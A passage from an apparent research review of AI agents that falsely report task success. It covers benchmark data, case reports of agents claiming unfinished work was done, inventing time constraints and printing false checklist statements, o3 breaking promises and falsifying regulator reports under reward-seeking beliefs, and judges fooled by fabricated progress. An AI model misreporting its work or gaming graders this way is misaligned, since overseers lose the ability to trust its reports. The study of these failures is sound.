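| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | +4.0 | −17.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +2.3 | −3.6 | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |

False reports fell for six of the ten models, though for one by only 0.1 points, and rose for the other four. The effect was largest for Claude Sonnet 4, which had ended 69.9 percent of its episodes with a false report. With the signals, about a third of those false reports disappeared. Its average episode also grew from 6.8 to 10.8 steps, so it seems to have kept trying where it had previously given up and made a false report, but the extra steps rarely led to a finished task. Hidden failures therefore cause some false reports, but most have another cause.

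An agent can report success despite a visible error message. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes asking an agent to set up new machines with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent said the task was done. When Greenblatt later asked about the machines, the agent readily acknowledged the failure. This is a case report, and it may not involve a false belief, since the agent apparently had the right information and left it out.

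### Results that the agent does not check

Chen and colleagues found that, for each of ten models, 65 to 88 percent of false success reports came at exactly zero progress, meaning that the agent had moved no closer to its target and changed nothing relevant to the task. Most of the others came after partial progress, such as an incomplete approach or a failed attempt to use an object. Few or none came when the task was more than three-quarters done, whereas most would have come near the end if agents made false reports mainly because they misjudged close calls.

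The researchers give two explanations that their data cannot distinguish. The agent may misjudge the state of the house, or it may report success as a default way to end the episode, whatever it has seen. The finding is descriptive, so it doesn't establish that failing to look caused the false reports, but it makes them hard to attribute to a subtle error in the last step.

Agents sometimes fail to give a correct report on an object they can see. In one family of tasks, the agent only has to observe a visible object and say, for example, whether it is on or off. GPT-5.4 met the benchmark's world-state condition in 92.8 percent of these episodes, but it both met that condition and gave a correct final report in only 72.0 percent.

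Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, add a check after each subgoal to see whether the agent's actions had the intended effect. Depending on the result, the agent moves on, tries again or makes a new plan. In their tests on live websites, carrying out the clicks and searches was a bigger obstacle than planning them. A sound plan is therefore weak evidence that the agent completed the subgoal. The checker can also be wrong, because it is a language model too.

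Search agents have a different kind of subgoal. If a question asks for a singer who meets four conditions, the agent has to find evidence for each. *When Is Enough Not Enough?* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 215 questions with at least three independent conditions. After each search, a separate language model recorded whether the evidence supported each condition, refuted it or left it unknown, and whether the agent affirmed the condition, denied it or did not address it. The paper calls it "illusory completion" when an agent treats a question as solved while at least one condition is unproven or false.

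This was common even among good agents. The most accurate of the existing systems, Tongyi DeepResearch, got 56.7 percent of the questions right, but 52.1 percent of its runs ended with an answer that had at least one unsupported condition. In 19.1 percent of its runs, the answer was correct but lacked evidence for at least one condition. An evaluation based only on the answers would count those runs as successes, even though the agent had not checked every condition.

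Ko and colleagues identify four patterns, which can occur together:

- **Bare assertion:** the agent affirms a condition for which it has found no evidence.
- **Overlooked refutation:** the agent has found evidence against a condition but doesn't reject the answer.
- **Stagnation:** three steps pass with no change in the evidence or the agent's stated views, and a condition remains unknown.
- **Premature exit:** the agent stops without having found evidence for a condition or addressed it.

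Only bare assertion clearly involves a false belief about what the agent has verified. In a premature exit, the agent may never have thought about the condition, and the researchers treat its silence as acceptance. That is reasonable for judging the answer, but it makes "illusory completion" broader than hallucinated success. Human annotators agreed with 93 percent of the model's verdicts on whether an answer was fully supported. This suggests that the model judges the evidence well, but it is weaker evidence of what the agents believed.

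### Plans that the agent treats as records

Without a separate record of the environment's state, an agent must infer from its trajectory what has happened, and it can mistake a planned step for a completed one.

Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, tested a simulated robot that works this way. The language model receives no separate, updated list of where objects are. In the first task, the robot has to put a mug, a box and a cube into a cupboard. In the second, it has to swap the mug and the cube, which requires a temporary place for one of them. The agent ends each task by stating whether it succeeded, and the researchers compare that statement with the state of the simulator.

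Three of the four models always or nearly always completed the first task, while Qwen3 Coder completed it 80 percent of the time. On the swap, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 44.4 percent of 81 runs, Qwen3 Coder in 66.2 percent of 320 and DeepSeek V3.1 in 75.5 percent of 306. DeepSeek claimed success in every run, including the roughly 75 that failed. Claude Sonnet 4 made no false claims, but none of its 16 runs failed, so they don't show how it would have reported a failure.

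Silent errors are an unlikely explanation, because the robot's tools reported in words whether each grab or placement had worked and, if not, why. No tool reported whether the whole swap was complete. Some agents refused to begin, saying the task was already done, which is the clearest sign that agents confused plans with events. The researchers counted a run as a failure after ten such refusals. The swap always followed the first task, so a model may have taken an earlier success as completing the new request. These results are correlational and come from one small house with fixed starting positions. The researchers also ran heavily compressed versions of Qwen and DeepSeek, and compression can make a model worse.

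*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) found that agents understate their progress more often than they overstate it. The opposite would be true if agents generally treated their plans as records of what they had done. Using τ²-bench, the researchers told agents to end each message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but not finished, or completed. They found the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and reading its state.

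Of the eleven models that ran the full set of telecom tasks, seven gave a tag almost every time and four hardly ever did. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at 90.6 to 99.4 percent of the checkpoints before any action and 87.3 to 88.9 percent after completion, but at only 5.8 to 11.5 percent in between. Among the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, 82 to 90 percent of the wrong but properly formed tags named a stage the agent had already left, and the rest indicated completion too early. Three newer models, including Claude Opus 5, were much better in the middle but right only 48 to 64 percent of the time at the end, where all their errors understated their progress.

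These are observations of what agents reported, and Advani found fewer false successes in telecom than in any other part of τ²-bench. They are still evidence against any explanation in which agents always lean towards claiming success.

In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues used scripted conversations with one step left, removed the tool that the agent needed, and said that another system would handle the step. Across nine models, false claims of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent of checkpoints. The step remained undone in both versions, so the state of the task can't explain the rise. This is evidence that the two changes together caused it, but doesn't show which one mattered. Some agents may also have taken "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do, which was true.

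The researchers then let the agents' reports control the run, using a gate that read each agent's progress marker to decide whether to continue. Eight models each attempted 12 scenarios six times. The gate stopped 22.7 percent of runs because the marker was missing and only 1.6 percent because the agent declared completion too early. The task completion rate was 13.0 percentage points lower for agents with the gate than for agents whose runs ended when they stopped calling tools. The agents with the gate also had extra instructions about reporting, so the gate may not account for the whole difference. Even so, a gate designed only to guard against false reports could do most of its damage when agents forget to report.

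### Reasoning that defends the earlier claim

A false belief does more harm when it survives contrary evidence. Ko and colleagues found that this can happen through overlooked refutation, although it was the rarest of the four patterns for their larger agent, at about 10 percent. An agent may miss a contradiction because it fails to connect a search result with a condition it read many steps earlier, not because it is defending its belief.

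Greenblatt reports behaviour that looks more like a defence. Agents had to ask a second agent to review their work before they stopped. When the reviewer pointed out a missing part, the first agent would often cite nonexistent time constraints or label the part as future work. When a dataset did not match the instructions, an agent might keep it and describe it as a control. Greenblatt also let agents exit only after they printed a statement that they had completed a checklist, and agents sometimes printed the statement when it was false.

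One of Greenblatt's cases shows how a claim can survive several checks. Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other things while it waits. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. The agent then described its work as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When told to remove the old versions, it did only part of the job and again did not say that the work was unfinished.

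These are case reports from one experienced user, Greenblatt, who says it is hard to tell whether the agents believe their excuses. Greenblatt mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, on difficult tasks with little supervision, where such behaviour is probably more common. None of the cases includes a comparison run in which the agent met the same objection without having made the earlier claim, so it is hard to distinguish a biased defence from ordinary poor judgement about what the task required.

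A false claim of success can also persist after the run that produced it. The robot built by Shaji and colleagues saves a summary of each task in a searchable memory, labelled with the agent's own judgment of whether the task succeeded. If that judgment is wrong, a later run may retrieve a failed procedure as an example of success. Memory reduced the number of tool calls on average, but its effect on success was mixed, and Qwen did slightly worse on the swap as memories accumulated. The researchers suspect that false labels were responsible, but they did not test this by correcting the labels.

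Greenblatt found that reviewing agents also sometimes believed false claims of success in other agents' write-ups, occasionally even when they had been told to look for the exact form of cheating involved. In one case, an agent merged several solutions without clearly warning that one of them cheated, but identified the cheating as soon as Greenblatt asked.

### Training that rewards the appearance of completion

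Greenblatt calls these behaviours "apparent-success-seeking". Across many kinds of task, the agent tends to make its work look successful, possibly at the expense of other aims. Greenblatt suggests that current models have acquired a loose collection of habits and motives that earned high scores in training, and doesn't think they pursue apparent success as a single, deliberate goal.

This training is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce whatever received a high reward. If a grader cannot easily check a task, it may give more credit to an agent that skips a difficult part without comment than to one that tries and visibly fails. Greenblatt observed that agents tended to skip the parts where they were most likely to fail and where completion was hardest to check, which fits this explanation. But Greenblatt had no access to the training and presents this explanation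 as a guess.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that agents have an incentive to hide failures when evaluators see only part of what happened. In the paper's example, an agent installing software can discard error messages. Suppose a working installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0, and an evaluator who sees no error thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the installation worked. A failed run then scores 0 if the error is visible and 0.8 if it is hidden.

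The general result concerns an agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Let *J* be the true average value of a policy and *J*_obs its average value as the evaluator sees it. For each run, the overestimation error is the amount by which the evaluator rates the run too highly, or zero if the evaluator does not. The underestimation error is defined the same way in the other direction. If *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ are the averages of these errors, then

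*J*_obs = *J* + *E*⁺ − *E*⁻.

Training on the evaluator's judgements favours the policy with the highest *J*_obs. If this policy is worse than the best one available, its *J* is lower but its *J*_obs is at least as high, so its *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must be larger. Compared with the best policy, the evaluator must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first "deceptive inflation" and the second "overjustification", in which the agent gives up some real value to make a good impression. They prove that at least one must occur, assuming that each state always produces the same observation and that evaluators tend to prefer the run that looks better to them.

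A proof of this kind shows what perfect training would favour, not what any particular model has learned. It also doesn't directly cover an agent's statement that it has finished. The researchers assume that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the environment, and they set aside cases where an agent describes its own results, such as falsely assuring its owner that investments are growing. Counting the agent's messages as part of the state would extend the model to these cases. The incentive would then presumably be stronger, since writing a false sentence is usually easier than hiding an error.

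*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports something close to this in training where a language model graded answers against a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain. As training went on, one model's answers increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric even when the required derivation or explanation was missing, and the grader could give such answers high scores. To measure the effect, the researchers had another model regrade the suspicious answers and quote the text that earned each point. The trend fits the explanation from training well, but it doesn't come from comparing a grader that rewards claims with an otherwise identical one that doesn't.

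Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, come closer to a causal test. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They then further trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as memos and articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse.

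Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although using the tool was the way to finish. The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40 and 24 percent. Results were similar in a second test, where the agent could finish only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

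The difference between copies of the same version is causal evidence that beliefs about the grader affect honesty. The growth of that difference from the early version to the late one is weaker evidence about training, because it comes from a single run in which the model's other abilities also changed. The researchers considered several other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and found none adequate. The versions differed much less when the researchers set two authorities against each other and neither was the grader.

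They also tested models given extra training in cheating for reward. On a harmless choice of programming style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points for one open model and from 2 to 15 for another. Training can therefore make a model more sensitive to what it thinks a grader wants, though the size of the effect differed greatly between these two models.

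None of this directly explains a false *belief* about a subgoal. An agent that promises not to use a tool and then uses it generally knows what it is doing, as one published transcript shows explicitly. Højmark and colleagues also note that a model can take actions that earn high reward without any concept of the reward. Training may therefore produce false reports in at least two ways. It may teach a model to aim for the grader's approval, or it may leave a habit of writing "done" at the end of a long run without any thought of graders, which would look much more like an honest mistake.

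Training the problem away by rewarding honesty more is not simple either. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examined how the rewards in reinforcement learning affect whether a model bluffs. When models judged whether programs were correct, almost no ratio of rewards made them more honest about faulty programs from the start without also leading them to call correct programs faulty. At a moderate ratio, two models still recognised correct programs about as often after 100 training steps as before, so the best setting rewarded honesty less than one designed only to expose faulty programs would. An agent making the corresponding error would report failure on finished work.

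### Whether agents simply lose track

A less troubling explanation is that agents lose track of what they have done. Long runs fill the context with plans, results and abandoned attempts, and a model may fail to work out from these which subgoals are complete, even if it has no tendency to exaggerate. If so, agents should mistake finished subgoals for unfinished ones as well as the reverse, and showing them an accurate record should reduce both errors.

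Both predictions have some support. The agents that Wang and colleagues studied mostly understated their progress, which an agent trying to look successful has little reason to do. Ko and colleagues tested the second prediction with LiveLedger, a tool that shows the agent an updated list of the conditions its evidence supports. For a simple search agent built on the model gpt-oss-120b, the share of runs ending with an unsupported condition fell from 76.3 to 49.8 percent, and accuracy rose from 39.1 to 50.7 percent. For Tongyi DeepResearch, which had more training in long searches, the share of such runs fell only from 52.1 to 51.4 percent.

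This is causal evidence that better records help some agents, but much of the improvement in the unsupported share may come from not stopping early. When the simple agent was forced to keep searching without the list, its unsupported share fell to 52.9 percent, almost as far as with the list. Accuracy rose to only 41.3 percent, however, so the list did help the agent find better answers. The larger agent's result may also be inflated, because the model that maintained its list also judged whether its conditions had support. A different model judged accuracy.

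Limited memory cannot explain all the cases. In OverclaimBench, every set of files fitted in the proprietary models' context windows, and Smyth and colleagues point out that the tool records that contradict an agent's claims are already in its context. Agents falsely claimed a complete review both in runs where they had read very little and in runs where they had read nearly everything. The household agents of Chen and colleagues could see their last 20 turns, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged fewer than seven steps per episode. An agent that reports success after seven steps with no progress can still see all of those steps, so forgetting is an unlikely cause, though the agent may have misread an image.

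Greenblatt saw Claude Opus 4.5 stop early most often near the end of its context window. Opus 4.6, which has a window five times as large, did so later in its runs. The models may have been overloaded. They could also have learned to finish before reaching the limit, if training penalised long answers or cut off runs that exceeded the window.

Software around the model can produce similar behaviour without any change in what the model learned. Fortune (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, audited nearly 7,000 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and concluded that it had become "lazy" and was ending its reasoning early. Anthropic traced the problem to several programming issues, including a change meant to make the model less wordy. This is the company's own account of one episode, but it is a reason not to attribute every early exit to reinforcement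 learning.

The most direct evidence against simple forgetting is that agents often give the right answer when asked. Greenblatt found that an agent that had just presented its work as finished would typically admit immediately that it wasn't if asked whether it had completed the full instructions, so the information was evidently still available to it. But the question is also a hint, and Greenblatt notes that asking an agent to look for issues can lead it to assume there is one. A fairer test would ask the same question of agents that had finished and count how many wrongly said they hadn't.

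## Rewards that score what the agent says or plans

Developers who train an agent, or search over its possible actions, need scores long before a task ends, but often no program can check what the agent has changed so far. Many developers therefore score the agent's words, plans and tool calls. These scores help only if they tend to rise as the task progresses, and there is reason to doubt this because agents sometimes report success after doing nothing.

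### What makes a signal intent-level

A score is purely intent-level if it depends only on the task's instruction and the agent's reasoning and actions, not on observations such as a tool's reply or a screenshot. One test is to keep everything the agent wrote but change the outcome, for example by making a refund fail instead of succeed. A purely intent-level score stays the same. Many scores are mixed because they also use observations. Changing only the reasoning, while keeping the actions and observations fixed, shows how much a mixed score depends on the agent's words.

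The simplest intent-level signal is an agent's score of its own progress. *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (2025) describes the scorer as a function that takes the task and the states so far and returns a number and a written rationale. Most systems use only the number. An airline agent might rate a conversation at 0.8 because it looks nearly finished, even if the refund never went through.

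A language model can also judge another agent's trajectory, often including its reasoning text. *IACM-RL* (2026) trains tool-using agents with separate reward layers for stated beliefs, actions and outcomes. Even the outcome layer relies partly on a judge, because it adds a bonus for switching to a user's new goal only if a language model's score for the switch passes a threshold.

A step-level reward model, or process reward model, is trained to score intermediate steps. *QLASS* (2025) uses a related quantity, the Q-value, which is the total future reward expected from taking a given action in a given state. It estimates Q-values from a tree of earlier runs, so they have a firmer basis than an untrained model's scores. When the search uses them on a new task, however, they are still predictions of what a step will achieve.

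Finally, a reward can give points for calling the expected tool. PROVE, a training method that Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) present in *Synthesize and Reward*, includes the term

*R*_name = (calls whose tool name appears in the reference solution) / (all calls).

One of the five terms in PROVE's reward scores a call without running it, so an agent that calls the right refund tool with an invented booking number scores 1 on that term. One of the other four terms does run each call. It gives a third of a point each for a tool name that exists, well-formed arguments and running without an error, so the failed refund still scores about two-thirds on this term.

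*MATCH* (2026) gives credit for a call's arguments only when the tool name is right. If a reward adds up points for names and arguments separately, an agent can earn credit for good arguments attached to the wrong tool. *MATCH* still compares the call with a reference call and doesn't check what the call changed. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a fixed program to check whether the environment could carry out each call.

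### How the scores steer a search

Tree search treats each situation an agent can reach as a node and each action as a branch to a new node. At each step, it uses a score to choose which node to extend. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) calls designing this score one of the most critical challenges in the field.

Early systems based rewards on the language model's own judgments. Tree of Thoughts (2023) had the model rate partial solutions one by one or vote among them. Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), also from 2023, added the model's score to a measure of how often the model proposed the same step, according to *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025). *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists WebPilot and AgentQ as other agents that use this kind of search.

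LATS builds on Monte Carlo tree search, which Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2025) explain in *ML-Tool-Bench*. From a parent node *p*, the search moves to the child *s* with the highest value of

*V*(*s*) + *w*√(ln *N*(*p*) / *N*(*s*)),

where *V* is the average score found so far through that node, *N* counts visits and *w* sets how much the search favours nodes it has rarely tried. Each new score enters the average of every node on the path that led to it. If the model gives a high score to a refund that never happened, all the steps before it look better too, and the search keeps coming back to them.

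*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) applies a simpler best-first search to realistic copies of websites. The agent actually performs each candidate action, and GPT-4o then rates the result using the instruction, the screenshots, the previous actions and the page address. The rating is 1 if the agent has succeeded, 0.5 if it has not succeeded but is on the way, and 0 if it has failed. The score is the average of 20 ratings. The search extends the most promising page, up to 20 times, and stops early if a score passes a set threshold. A false score can therefore send the search down the wrong branch or end it on an unfinished task, and either mistake uses up budget.

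A current system, the Budget-Aware Value Tree, comes from Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*. One model both proposes actions and scores them. Because models tend to be overconfident about their own work, it scores only how much the latest step added:

*V*(new node) = Φ(*V*(parent) + Δ),

where Δ is the model's estimate of the gain and Φ keeps the value within a fixed range. If Δ is zero or negative, the agent tries something different. If it is positive, the agent continues, and once *V* reaches a threshold the agent writes its answer.

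The chance of choosing a node is proportional to *V*^(1/*r*), where *r* is the fraction of the budget left. Suppose two branches have values of 0.8 and 0.4. With the full budget, the search picks the 0.8 branch two-thirds of the time, but with a quarter of the budget left it does so 94 percent of the time. If the 0.8 is a mistake, the search becomes more likely to follow it as the budget left for recovering shrinks.

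Li and colleagues prove that, with enough budget, their search will reach the threshold with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The proof assumes that the score rises by at least a fixed amount at every step along some path. A branch that reaches the threshold produces an answer, but the proof doesn't show that the answer will be correct.

### Why developers use these scores anyway

When an agent almost never completes a task, a check at the end teaches it little, because nearly every run earns zero, however close it came. Abdelaziz and colleagues saw a version of this problem in pilot training. Their models learned to write valid calls well before they reliably chose the right tools, so they earned the reward for completing the required steps too rarely to learn much from it. Rewarding the right tool name gave them more frequent feedback, and removing that reward lowered scores by about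 9 points in total across three benchmarks.

Rewarding an agent for covering the steps in a reference solution encourages it to make extra calls, because some of them may match. PROVE therefore penalizes agents that exceed a call limit, which is six for a task whose reference solution has four calls.

Chittepu and colleagues compared frequent scores with verified ones, using agents that built prediction models for data-science competitions with 61 tools. They measured how often each method produced a valid run on six competitions. The table gives the medians for agents based on GPT-4.1-mini.

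| Search method | What earns a reward | Valid runs |
|---|---|---|
| Final result only | A trained model or a valid submission | 10% |
| LATS | A language model's estimate of progress | 35% |
| Checked stages | Ten intermediate stages, confirmed in the actual data and tool logs | 70% |

LATS, which uses an unverified score at every step, did better than a search with only a verified reward at the end. Checking every stage gave the best results, but someone has to write the checks. The search with checked stages also gave the agent written feedback when a stage failed, which LATS did not, so feedback may explain part of its advantage over LATS. Feedback cannot explain why LATS beat the search with only a final reward, because that search had it too. LATS cost 3.5 times as much as the better methods, and Chittepu and colleagues found that its scores became inconsistent on long runs and led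 it to favour failed branches.

On web tasks, search guided by self-scoring produced about two-thirds of the improvement that search guided by the benchmark's true reward did. Koh and colleagues tested the same agent on 200 tasks. It completed 24.5 percent without search, 37.0 percent when GPT-4o's scores guided the search, and 43.5 percent when the true reward did. Much of the gain from GPT-4o's scores depended on averaging, since a single answer raised the rate only to 28.5 percent. The true reward gave no credit for partial progress, so better scoring could possibly exceed 43.5 percent.

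Li and colleagues tested tree search on four sets of questions that require several searches. A tree that chose its next node at random got 21.5 percent right on average, less than the 26.8 percent from a majority vote over independent attempts. Adding the model's own scores raised the tree's accuracy to 30.9 percent, and also taking the remaining budget into account raised it to 38.8 percent. The agents only looked things up in a copy of Wikipedia, so this is good evidence that self-scores help an agent choose between lines of enquiry, but not that they would reveal a cancellation that never took effect.

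Some actions also have to be judged before they are taken. An effect check can confirm that the airline refunded the right card, but only after the money has moved. Stopping a bad action in time requires a forecast of what it will do. Koh and colleagues note that real-world search would need to avoid actions that are hard to undo, such as placing an order, and they suggest building this restriction into the score. They also estimate that scoring a page costs about half as much as choosing the next action.

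For some tasks, what the agent says or plans may be the only thing to score. A program can compare two databases, but it can't easily tell whether an essay is persuasive or a research plan is sensible. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* recommends different signals for different tasks, including process reward models where intermediate steps need verification, and execution feedback where the logic is unclear until the code runs.

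### Changing only the agent's words

All these benefits require scores that track real progress. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested whether a judge's verdict depends on what an agent did or on how the agent described it. The researchers took 800 trajectories of agents doing 659 website tasks, such as booking and shopping. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the reasoning in each step and left every action and screenshot unchanged. Nine models that can read text and images then judged whether the agent had succeeded. Since only the reasoning differed, any systematic change in the verdicts came from the rewriting.

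In one task, the agent had to find a hot spring package starting on March 30, but it clicked on March 31. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly marked the run as a failure. In the rewritten version, the agent claimed in its reasoning that it had selected March 30, and the same judge marked the run as a success, although the record still included the click on March 31.

Fabricated claims of progress had the largest effect. The table shows, for four of the judges, the false acceptance rate with the original reasoning and how many percentage points the fabricated claims added. The last column gives the increase when the prompt warned the judge not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly.

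| Judge | Original reasoning | Increase with fabricated progress | Increase with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.4% | 7.5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.6% | 7.5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 27 | 18 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41.9% | 36 | 32 |

GPT-4o went from accepting 29 percent of failures to 56 percent. The paper's headline increase of up to 90 percent is also a relative change, not 90 percentage points. Rewriting that made the agent sound more confident without adding claims typically added 5 to 10 points. Blaming imaginary faults in the website also led to failures being accepted. In one case, the agent never identified a hotel and sent in a contact form instead, which the judge accepted as a reasonable workaround.

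The remedies helped only partly. A rubric of key points helped less consistently than a warning. Taking a majority vote of 32 verdicts instead of 4 reduced GPT-4o's relative increase from about 93 to 84 percent. Hiding the reasoning removed the problem, but the judges recognised fewer real successes, about 13 points fewer for o4-mini. In general, the measures that made judges harder to fool also made them reject more good runs. The paper concludes that the remedies mostly make judges stricter without making them better at telling real progress from fake.

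The study relied on GPT-5 to label whether the agent had really succeeded in 500 of the trajectories. The researchers compared GPT-5's labels with one person's on 50 tasks, and they agreed every time. But the scores reported for other models on those tasks imply that only two or four of the 50 runs were successes, so the comparison is weak evidence that GPT-5 recognises success. GPT-5 did reject all of the failures, which matters more in a study of false acceptance.

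### Judging ordinary trajectories

Advani tested five models, with five prompts, as judges of text that agents had written themselves. The judges received roughly 300 customer-service runs from τ²-bench, divided about equally among false successes, true successes and honest failures. They classified whether the agent had completed the task and gave a confidence level. Some prompts included a checklist or an instruction to go through the run turn by turn, and others left out the agent's closing message or everything the agent said.

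The results are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, the AUROC is the chance that the judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random true success. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, scored 0.640, so it misranked more than a third of the pairs of false and true successes. GPT-4o scored 0.488 on the full trajectory.

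Three of the judges also received the task's full specification, including the actions the agent should have taken. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.632 and GPT-4o scored 0.529, so missing information about the task cannot be the main problem.

Advani argues that confident wording misleads judges. Three judges rated how likely each run was to have failed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their ratings were 0.27 to 0.36 lower for runs that contained phrases of completion than for runs that ended in an honest failure. That comparison alone is not convincing, because an agent that says it cannot process a refund gives the judge good reason to record a failure. However, the gap hardly changed when Advani removed explicit failure markers from the honest runs.

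The direct evidence supports the same conclusion but is weak. Removing the closing message improved the scores of four of the five judges, by at most 0.08. With about 100 runs in each group, chance alone could easily move a score by 0.04. In a small second test, GPT-4o took failed runs in which the agent had admitted failure and rewrote the endings to claim success. Two judges each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases. The rewrites both removed the admission and added confidence, so the test can't show how much each change mattered.

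Advani also reports that judges did no better than 0.54 on AppWorld. All 200 of those runs had failed, half with a false claim of success and half with an honest report, so the score measures only which kind of failure the judges rated as worse, not whether they could tell failure from success. The judges also saw only a list of calls, without the apps' replies.

The two studies' results seem to conflict on how well judges do on ordinary text. In *Gaming the Judge*, o4-mini accepted only 6 percent of failures and recognised 80 percent of successes before any rewriting, far better than guessing. Advani's test was harder because it compared successes only with failures in which the agent had claimed success. The tasks also differ. A wrong date may be visible in a screenshot, but a refund that breaks the airline's rules can look just like one that follows them. Intent-level scores may therefore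 track progress fairly well in general and still fail on hallucinated successes.

Advani found that the text contains signs of failure that the judges missed. A simple classifier, trained on word patterns in runs with known outcomes, reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks. If a company could review only a tenth of its runs, the classifier would catch 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent for the best judge. But its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when it moved between airline and retail tasks, and rewriting the ending fooled it in 10 of 50 cases. It is better suited to choosing runs for people to review than to setting rewards, because training on its scores would probably teach agents to avoid the words it relies on.

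### Stronger judges and judges that look for themselves

None of the judges in these two studies is among the strongest models of late 2026, and there are some signs that better models are harder to manipulate. Fabricated progress added far fewer points to o4-mini's false acceptance rate than to Pixtral-12B's, and *Gaming the Judge* used a stronger model, GPT-5, to label most of its data. But o4-mini's false acceptance rate still more than doubled, and the reasoning models in Advani's study did no better than the others. The exact error rates are probably out of date, but it isn't safe to assume that newer judges have solved the problem.

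The increases of 20 to 30 points are closer to a worst case than to a forecast, because real agents don't write like a model told to invent progress at every step. But *Gaming the Judge* also includes a test in which agents wrote their own reasoning. Two agents built on the same model attempted 50 web tasks, one told to report problems plainly and the other told to sound confident and treat problems as minor. They succeeded about equally often, but two judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 20 and 23 points. An agent in training might learn to write this way without being told to if confident wording earned it a higher reward.

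Screenshots give a judge limited protection against fabricated progress, because the judge must read the right fact from the image before it can check the agent's account. Models with stronger visual reasoning were harder to fool. But fabricated progress misled GPT-4o more when it saw the screenshots (27 points) than when it read captions of them (17.5 points), possibly because GPT-5-mini, which wrote the captions, read the pages more accurately than GPT-4o did.

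A more promising approach is to let the judge inspect the environment. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the final state of each run involving files, databases or office documents, and gave judges tools to examine it. For web research, the judges could search for evidence. The benchmark has 516 runs and scores judges by F1, which combines the share of accepted runs that were good with the share of good runs that were accepted. Tools raised GPT-5-mini's score from 59 to 72 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64 to 77. Letting judges use the tools more raised scores further, but more reasoning did not consistently help.

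These scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that accepts every run gets an F1 of 67 when half the runs are successes. Shi and colleagues describe their file and database runs as balanced, and GPT-5-mini with tools scored between 67 and 68 on them. F1 alone also doesn't give the false acceptance rate, which a developer would need before using the judge as a reward. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 without tools, so a strong model that only reads transcripts can compete with a weaker one that inspects the environment. The researchers gave tools to only two models in their main comparison because of cost, and Gemini 3 Pro was not one of them.

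A program written for the task can grade runs more accurately than a language model. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared the two on 120 runs in desktop software. A language model that picked out the relevant steps from the agent's reasoning and actions agreed with human graders on 95 runs, while a hard-coded verifier that read the application's state agreed on 113. In programs such as Blender, the evidence of success may be in a log or an intermediate file that never appears on the screen, so the language model had to guess at facts that the verifier could look up.

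## How false progress changes the cost of a search

A false report of success can shorten a run but increase the total number of tool calls needed to complete the task. Suppose an airline agent reports a refund after six calls although the refund failed, while a more careful agent notices the failure and completes the refund in ten. The first agent uses four fewer calls. But if the airline later finds that the customer never got the money and has to reopen the case, the six calls were wasted, and a second run adds more calls to the total.

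Which effect is larger depends mainly on how much work the agent must redo after the error is found, and on whether the saved budget can be used for other tasks. Simple probability models define both effects precisely. Researchers have measured parts of these models, but mostly on mathematics problems and short programs, not on agents that change databases.

### A chain of subgoals

Consider a task with *n* subgoals in a fixed order. The agent attempts each subgoal until a verifier accepts an attempt, then moves to the next. Each attempt uses one unit of the search budget and truly succeeds with probability *p*. The verifier accepts every true success, and it accepts a failed attempt with probability *f*, its false acceptance rate. Errors are detected only after the last subgoal, when a final check that is always correct and uses no budget either confirms that the task is complete or sends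 the agent back to the first subgoal.

The verifier accepts an attempt if it succeeded, or if it failed and the verifier missed the failure. The probability of acceptance is therefore

*s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

The agent needs 1/*s* attempts on average to get past each subgoal, so a run costs *n*/*s*. An accepted subgoal is really complete with probability *p*/*s*, and all *n* of them are complete with probability (*p*/*s*)^*n*. Dividing the cost of a run by the chance that it really succeeds gives

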